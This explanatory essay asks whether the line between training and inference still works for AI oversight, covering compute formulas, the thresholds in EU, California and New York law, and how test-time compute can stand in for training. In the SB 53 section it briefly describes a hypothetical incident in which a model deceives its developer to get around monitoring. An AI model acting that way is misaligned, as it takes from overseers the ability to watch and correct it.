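# Is the line between training and inference still a stable boundary for AI oversight?

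## What training and inference are, and what oversight uses the difference for

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by doing arithmetic with a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model responds to what a user types. Training is both the computation that sets the weights and the computation that produces the data or feedback used to set them. Inference is running the model to produce output, which doesn't change the weights.

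Most rules for advanced AI depend on the difference between training and inference. They are written for a developer who trains a model, stops, tests the result and then releases it. Under these rules, the amount of computation used in training determines which models need attention, and the main checks come just before release. Whether this approach still works depends on what training and inference involve, and on what regulators need the distinction for.

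### The arithmetic

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and adds up the products, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next one.

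Training also starts with a forward pass, but on text whose next token the training program already has. The program calculates a single number, the loss, that measures how far the model's probabilities were from the right answer. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the loss, and by how much. The program adjusts all the weights slightly based on these results and moves on to the next batch of text.

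The unit of cost is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. In a forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP, the standard count that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses. The backward pass costs twice as much, because each layer has to compute two things. One is how the loss depends on the layer's weights, which the program needs for the nudge. The other is how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. Each takes another 2 FLOP per weight. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, gives the derivation for a layer with n weights: 2n + 2n + 2n = 6n. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

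- training compute ≈ 6 × P × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × P for each token

*Transformer Math*, a guide by the open-source research group EleutherAI, traces the first formula to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind on how models improve with scale.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with it takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³, or 2 × 10¹⁴, FLOP (ignoring the compute used to read the question). The training run therefore uses thirty billion times as much compute as one answer.

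Training takes more compute than any single request, but a popular model answers so many requests that inference often takes more in total over its lifetime. If we set the two formulas equal, the parameter count cancels out, and inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. In this example, that means 30 trillion tokens, or a month of use at a billion such answers a day. For widely used models, according to the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

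Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in the University of Washington lecture *Scaling*, estimate the cost of training the largest of Meta's original Llama models, which has 65.2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.48 × 10²³ FLOP. On Nvidia's A100 chips running at an ideal rate, that would take about 380,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.5 million. They put the real figures at about 1 million chip-hours and $4 million, partly because chips sit idle while they wait for one another. The FLOP total is the same in both cases, so a rule written in FLOP treats efficient and inefficient training runs alike.

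The formulas are approximations. They leave out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reading 4,096 tokens at a time, *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count of 1.12 times 6PD. The gap widens as the text gets longer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* written at Google DeepMind, estimates that attention takes as much computation as everything else at around 64,000 tokens for a large model of typical proportions. For a mixture of experts, a popular design that uses only some of its weights for each token, P should count only the weights in use. None of these corrections matters much to a regulator whose thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

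More importantly, a third of the arithmetic in training is a forward pass, the same operation used in inference. The difference is whether the weights are then changed. A developer can also run a model for hours without changing its weights, just to generate material the model will later learn from, as in reinforcement learning. These runs count as training by the definition above, even though the hardware is doing inference during them.

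### From pre-training to release

Developers usually begin with pre-training, a single very large run in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large, varied body of text. Post-training then includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The arithmetic is the same as before; *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), for instance, counts each update as 6 × parameters × tokens.

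Post-training used to take little compute compared with pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put the compute for fine-tuning at usually about 1% of pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was 14%. But they cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their fine-tuning figures date from before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

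The developer eventually picks a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and stops changing it. The developer tests this frozen copy for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then releases it, either as a service or by publishing the weights. From then on, every request runs on a copy of the same weights, and conversations don't change them. When a chatbot seems to remember last week's chat, the software has typically saved notes and added them to the new input. An improved version is a new checkpoint, which in principle requires a new round of tests.

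The mathematics doesn't require this order, and a developer could run a backward pass after every conversation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many AI laws borrow, lists a similar series of phases in the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and adds that they are often iterative and "not necessarily sequential". Freezing the weights is an industry habit that oversight has come to depend on.

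### The model and the system around it

A chatbot can change even while its model's weights are frozen, because the model is only one part of the AI system that a user deals with. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find a usable distinction between models and systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, they propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which specifies exactly how to compute with them, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts.

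On this view, the model includes its weights and any adapter, a small set of extra trained weights added to a frozen model to adjust it. It does not include the system prompt (standing instructions that the software puts before every conversation), a database that the software searches for relevant documents, or the setting that controls how random the output is. Filters on inputs and outputs are harder to classify because some contain trained weights of their own. Sun and colleagues treat the ordinary safety filters that a company ships with its model as part of the system.

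The distinction has already come up in a criminal trial. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had integrated another company's language model and argued that the model was inherently capable of explicit output. The court focused on the changes they had made around the model, including altered system prompts and weakened safety constraints. In Sun and colleagues' reading of the case, these changes altered the system's behavior although nobody had modified the model.

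So the weights can stay exactly as the developer tested them while the product people use changes weekly. Developers seem to have recognized this in how they name their safety documents. OpenAI called its document for GPT-3 a "model card" and switched to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7.

### Three jobs for one line

First, oversight uses the line between training and inference as a trigger. Regulators cannot examine every model, but they can select models by total training compute. European Union law, for example, imposes heavier duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 100-billion-parameter model from the example, trained on 10 trillion tokens, falls below that threshold but would cross it with about 17 trillion.

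The line also determines when to test a model. If training ends, there is a time when the model is complete but not yet available to the public. Testing earlier means examining an unfinished model, and testing later may be too late to prevent harm.

Finally, the line between training and inference gives testers a fixed object to test. A test result describes one set of weights and stays informative only while those weights are in use. OECD's *What is AI?*, an explainer on the organisation's definition of an AI system, says that adaptation after deployment can invalidate earlier assurances about safety. An assurance would then have to cover every future version under every possible course of incoming data, which the explainer calls a "considerably more difficult problem than assuring a static system". As a partial remedy, it proposes building automated tests into the adaptation process.

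These jobs can fail separately, though people often treat them as one. Suppose a company lets its model reason ten times longer before answering. If the answers improve, the model has become more capable with no extra training compute, so the trigger misses the change, but the weights are still the ones the company tested. Now suppose the company instead updates the weights a little every night from user feedback. The training total hardly changes and the trigger works as well as before, but last month's tests were run on weights that are no longer in use. Or suppose the company finishes a model and uses it for its own research for six months before release. The FLOP count is right and the weights are fixed, but a check timed to the release comes six months late. The question of whether the line is holding up is too vague to answer unless we specify which job we mean.

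### Why training compute became the trigger

Of the three jobs, only the trigger depends on a specific number, and Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for that number in 2024. They argued that training compute is easy to calculate. Developers know it in advance, because nobody starts a run costing millions of dollars without planning it, so duties such as protecting the weights from theft can apply while training is still under way. Outsiders can verify it, because a cloud company can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Training compute also rises with spending. They estimated the chip rental for a run of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million and for 10²⁶ at about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and everything beyond the final run. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms.

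The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute makes the law simpler to draft, because it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure and so needs one threshold instead of two. That figure doesn't show how much compute a model takes to run. Farhadi and Pratt point out that training a model with 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 60 billion parameters on half a trillion. By the 2P formula, though, the smaller model takes half as much compute per token to run.

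All of this matters only if training compute is related to danger, and the argument for that is weaker, as its defenders admitted from the start. More compute goes with lower loss, which tends to go with greater ability, which tends to go with greater risk. Because each link is loose, Heim and Koessler called compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and concludes that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use them mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

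The proposal was therefore to use compute only as an initial filter. Closer examination of the models it caught, especially tests of their capabilities, would determine which safeguards they needed. Heim and Koessler compared this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. It is acceptable for such a filter to catch some harmless models, but missing dangerous ones is much worse because nobody then examines them more closely.

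One argument for using training compute in oversight is that it is hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it gets a weaker model. This holds for a given architecture and training algorithm, and it assumes that the model's ability comes from training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* already noted that a developer could get around this by moving some of the computation from training to inference, ending up with an equally capable system. The article suggested that the expense might make companies hesitate to do this at scale.

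Heim and Koessler also wanted to count only pre-training compute. They reasoned that the known relationships between compute and performance described pre-training, that post-training was too small to matter, and that remeasuring compute for every fine-tuned version would be a nuisance. The first two reasons were based on the models of the time. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that pre-training might become less important to a model's final capabilities, which would make pre-training compute a worse proxy for them or even a useless one. They expected any such change to be gradual.

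## Where current laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all tie duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, as did a US executive order that is no longer in force. The four differ in when the developer has to act and which version of the model a duty covers. Several of the duties don't depend on a release.

| Rule | Training compute | Release | Model version | Continuing conduct |
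| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not needed | No separate rule | Reports on planned and ongoing training, security and test results |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP; capability can also bring a model in | Duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market | The provider's later versions all count as one model | Risk assessment throughout the model's lifecycle |
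| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, later training included | Public report due by the time of release | New report for a "substantially modified" version | Incident reports, regular summaries of risks from internal use, yearly review of safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Transparency duties close to California's | Later training adds to the original total | Incident reports within 72 hours |

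### The first threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, to require AI developers to report to the federal government. The order described the models of concern partly by what they could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. But until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

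The order required developers above the compute threshold to report their planned and ongoing training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests, even if they never sold the model. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but California's law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations," word for word.

### The European presumption

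The EU's rules have two levels. The lower level covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As an indicative test, the European Commission asks whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play chess doesn't qualify, because it can't do anything else. Providers of general-purpose models mostly have to keep documentation, follow copyright law and summarize their training data.

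The heavier duties, including model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity, apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

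A provider can rebut the presumption, but doing so is hard. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, who can submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission doesn't accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's FAQ describes this as a route for risky models that the compute figure misses. EU law can therefore, in principle, cover a developer who gets frontier performance from a small training run. In practice, this power is weaker than the threshold, because only the compute figure obliges a provider to notify the Commission. For a model below the threshold, the Commission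 must first notice it, and a designation takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total computation before pre-training starts, so the duty to notify can apply before there is a model to test. If the estimate falls below the threshold, providers have to keep tracking the total during training and for the rest of the model's life. An annex to the guidelines covers which computation counts toward the total.

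The meaning of "most advanced" also changes over time. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise, while the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. A model just above the threshold was near the frontier in 2023, but today the provider of such a model could plausibly argue that it is far behind.

### One model from the first run to the last update

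The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 drop the idea that every change to the weights makes a new model, and define "model" broadly instead. Developers now derive models from one another by several methods, such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and merging the weights of two models. The Commission concluded that this makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

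Under that definition, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Everything the provider does to the model after that run, before or after putting it on the market, counts as part of the same model. But a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Suppose a company pre-trains a model in January, puts it through reinforcement learning in the spring, starts selling it in June and updates the weights in September. The Commission treats all of this as one model, with one set of documents to keep up to date and one running total of compute, although an engineer would probably count several checkpoints and at least two models. If the total is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in June and the September update adds 2 × 10²⁴, the model crosses the threshold three months after going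 on sale, and the company has to notify the Commission then.

Similarly, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Release is surely one of those decisions, but the duty starts before release and continues after it, so a single check of a frozen model would not be enough.

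The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Placing a model on the market also still matters. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the EU market (some internal uses count as doing so), and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. That exclusion fits poorly with treating a model's lifecycle as beginning on the first day of pre-training.

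The Commission has mainly blurred the boundaries between stages of training and between training before and after release. The compute total still separates training from inference, because longer reasoning at inference doesn't raise it. The duty of continuous assessment might still cover a model that becomes more capable through longer reasoning, since it applies to the model's use as well as its development. That depends on how providers and the Commission interpret "continuously".

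Treating every version as one model also has a drawback. A rule that applied to each new model would make it clear when to test again. Under the lifecycle rule, the provider has to decide which updates are important enough to test, and a long series of small updates may never look like a key decision.

### A figure from 2023, under review

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without reopening the whole Act by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary EU law. In its answers to common questions, the Commission goes further and says it "must adjust this threshold when necessary" to keep up with technology.

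Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted the compute threshold raised to lighten the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order seems poor if the Commission would use those criteria to designate models by capability, because it has to rely more on designation where the compute threshold falls short.

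By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new figure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the threshold outdated and wrote that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The complaint is that it catches too many models. The threshold was meant to single out the most advanced ones, and it does that poorly once dozens are above it.

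The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes changes that include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and a ban on apps that create nude images of people without consent, but not a new compute threshold. There is also no official technical standard yet for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission hasn't asked the standards bodies to write one and points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but only following an official standard would create a legal presumption that it does.

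Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information. The Commission's AI Office seems to want to use these powers sparingly. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and plans to use formal powers where talks fall short. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

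### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

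A developer that spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, though neither stage alone would reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, but California and the EU chose to count later training as well. Running the finished model for customers adds nothing to the total under either law.

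Most of the law's weight falls on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Its duties attach to different moments:

- Before or at the time of deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, a developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets itself, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.
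- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Only the first of these is an ordinary release check. "Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party, so the company's own use doesn't trigger it. The other two can arise at any time. For example, a critical incident could occur in the middle of training if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

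California treats new versions in the opposite way to the EU. An update can require a new report, but only if it is "substantial", and each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides that. A company that changes its weights slightly every night could go a long time without producing a version it considers substantially modified. But the frameworks are public, so outsiders can see what each company counts as substantial.

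The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler claimed much the same advantages for training compute, so these criteria favor keeping some compute threshold. The department makes its recommendations to the legislature and, unlike the European Commission, can't change the threshold itself.

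New York's definition is now almost word for word the same as California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, along with any model distilled from one of these. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation rule. The law firm Davis Polk likewise reads the compute total as including later training and fine-tuning.

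The amendment also removed the distillation rule, which is the more interesting change. A company can distill a large model into a small one for a fraction of the large model's training compute, and the small one may keep much of the ability. The original law would have covered the small model because it was distilled from a large one. The amended law covers it only if it reaches 10²⁶ operations, like any other model, and most distilled models presumably won't.

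The amendments made New York's law milder in other ways. They replaced the compute test for a large frontier developer with a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state has already opened a portal where the largest developers must register by that date, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier law that starts in 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

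### Frontier models below the line

Until recently it was hard to say how well 10²⁶ picks out the most capable models, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

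*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training, which covers reinforcement learning. These models would therefore fall below California's threshold under the state's own counting method.

In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's SB 53. But the law's main duties apply model by model. A developer's safety framework has to cover its frontier models, a transparency report is due for each new or substantially modified frontier model, and incidents have to be reported only if they involve a frontier model. For a Claude model below the line, the law only encourages incident reports.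 Anthropic may still publish all the same information about that model, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement, McCandlish similarly argues that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models and has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

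That belief is a reason not to generalize too far from the disclosure, which covers only one company. The company has no more access to its competitors' figures than the public does. The disclosure also doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a better training method helps large runs as well as small ones. The disclosure is also no evidence that Claude models fall outside the EU AI Act, because a model can be well under 10²⁶ and still above 10²⁵.

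It does show that algorithmic progress has made the number outdated, because better methods get more ability out of each operation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Kaplan uses the comparison to show how much reinforcement learning can add after pre-training.

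Algorithmic progress strains the law differently from test-time compute, where a finished model gives better answers by doing more computation for each one. With algorithmic progress, the extra ability is in the weights by the time training ends, so a tester can find it before release, and so can later testers. Only the law's trigger has failed, because it didn't require anyone to test the model. With test-time compute, the test result also depends on how much computation the tester allows the model to use, and users may later allow more.

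Legislators can respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the compute threshold, but this doesn't work for test-time compute, which isn't counted in the training total. If new methods make training three times as efficient, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶, and a threshold cut to a third would still cover it. Legislators would have to repeat the cut as methods improve, and each cut would also bring in older, weaker models. In California and New York this would be less of a burden than it seems, because the revenue test already spares small companies the heaviest duties.

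Europe may instead raise its threshold, as France and Germany have urged. Anthropic is asking for the figure the EU already has. If the Commission raised its threshold tenfold, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Article 51 would still cover any that were as capable as the most advanced models, but Anthropic would no longer have to notify the Commission about them, and the Commission would have to establish their capabilities itself.

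## How far test-time compute can replace training compute

If test-time compute could replace training compute without limit, a developer could train a model below any compute threshold and make up the difference by using more compute when running the model. How much it can make up depends on the method and the task, and whether this reduces total compute depends on how many answers the developer needs.

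### Spending more on one answer

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Each token takes one forward pass, so a model that must answer immediately can do little computation. If it writes out intermediate steps first, later passes can use them as input, which lets the model build on earlier steps or detect errors in them. This text is called a chain of thought, and since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long ones. Writing 50,000 tokens takes more than fifty times as much compute as writing 1,000, because attention takes more compute per token as the text grows.

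Another method is to ask the same question many times. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ, and one may succeed where the others fail. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and 95% in three hundred. If its chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help.

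Applying the formula to a whole test using the average p gives too high a figure, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the problems on any one attempt, and never solves the other half. The average p is 10%, so the formula predicts that fifty attempts per problem will solve over 99% of the test, when the true figure is 50%. On real tests the difficulty is more spread out. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often rises by a steady amount with every tenfold increase in attempts, over four orders of magnitude.

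*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls the first method sequential and the second parallel. Search combines the two. The software has the model propose several next steps, scores the partial solutions, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. The best-known example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure calls the network thousands of times to look ahead. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the program is rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, using the same weights, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players (Toby Ord, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, 2025).

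### Recognising a right answer

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a hundred attempts will produce perhaps one right answer. A user who can't tell which answer is right and picks one at random will still succeed only 1% of the time, so the other ninety-nine attempts are wasted compute.

Software can sometimes pick the right answer by running a program against a set of tests or checking a formal proof line by line. Where no such check exists, it can take a majority vote, but this works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely when p is 1%. It can also ask a second model to score the answers, but the result is only as good as the scorer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses this case mathematically and concludes that extra inference beats extra training when the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage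 shrinks as the task gets harder.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI put numbers on the difference in 2023. They estimated how much training compute each method could save, at most, and how much extra inference it took to do so. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures, which include these:

| Method | Training compute saved, at most | Extra inference needed |
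| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 orders of magnitude (1,000 times) | 6 orders of magnitude (1,000,000 times) |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 order of magnitude (10 times) | 1.45 orders of magnitude (28 times) |
| Tree search of the AlphaGo kind | 1.6 orders of magnitude (40 times) | 1.6 orders of magnitude (40 times) |

When answers are easy to check, a developer can keep gaining from more samples for a very long time. Sampling can replace only a factor of ten in training compute when they are hard to check. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference, in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude in the other. They had no figures for chains of thought, the method reasoning models now rely on.

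Checking also helps before the final answer, because a model that learns why an attempt failed can correct it. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several strategies on 15 hard coding tasks, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and giving each strategy the same token budget. When the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a model that only reasoned for longer improved from solving 60% of the tasks to 73%. Picking the best of several independent attempts stayed at about 80%. A loop in which the model received feedback and tried again started lowest, at 58%, and reached 93%. At 20,000 tokens, the loops solved nearly everything, while the other two strategies had levelled off well below that. With only 15 tasks, each is worth almost seven percentage points, so the exact figures matter less than the ranking of the strategies.

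Test-time compute raises some abilities much more than others. It works well for mathematics and programming, and probably also for breaking into computers, since the attacker finds out at once whether an attack worked. It probably helps less with developing new laboratory procedures, because checking them requires a laboratory.

### Lifting a model over the threshold

In February 2025, five months after OpenAI announced o1, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that a large shift of computation into deployment would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". He started from the estimates of Villalobos and Atkinson and others, by which ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. From these he took a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude:

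- effective training compute = actual pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference would match one trained with close to 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure Ord uses as his example (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). It would need about 27 times more inference to match a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and about 720 times more to match one at California's 10²⁶. Ord expected people to use extra inference this way first on a small number of important tasks, where a very high factor is affordable.

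Legislators can't easily fix the training-compute threshold by adding inference compute to the total. As Ord explains, the present rules are meant to identify dangerous models. A total that included inference would depend on how people use a model, which its developer can't know in advance.

Ord also gave the main objection to his own argument. Many techniques reach a plateau, a level of performance that no further inference can exceed, and getting past it takes researchers time. A GPT-4-class model given 100,000 times more inference might be unable to use most of it. But Ord thought the plateaus were rising quickly, because OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The two models were trained differently, however, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model can make use of a 10,000-fold increase.

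The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a revised version with softer wording in October 2025. Ord now writes that inference scaling "potentially" undermines measures based on training compute, and in one section he describes it as complicating the strategy rather than "breaking" it. He keeps the example of a 10²⁴ model performing like a 10²⁷ one, but adds that legislators needn't abandon compute thresholds, because heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be those that used a lot of compute.

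The older figures support the softer version. Ord's example needs an exchange that holds across four orders of magnitude of inference. In Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, only repeated sampling with a check that takes little compute reaches that far, and its rate is worse than 0.7. A million times more inference replaces a factor of a thousand in training, so 10,000 times more would replace a factor of about a hundred. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then match one trained with 10²⁶, which is still enough to reach California's line, but only on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise finds that the exchange works over a limited range, "often a few orders of magnitude".

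### What the benchmark results show

The 2023 estimates describe models that were not built to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested Ord's argument on newer models. The work came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be a serious problem for the proposal if a model trained just under that limit performed like one trained far above it.

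Ruiloba Portilla combined public test results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. The results come from four benchmarks, which cover science questions, competition mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model produced and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

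Ruiloba Portilla found that scores rise as models use more tokens and then flatten, whichever half-year the models were released in. Newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they can also use more tokens before their scores stop improving. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend across release periods. So Ord was right that the plateaus move, but they did not disappear in any period.

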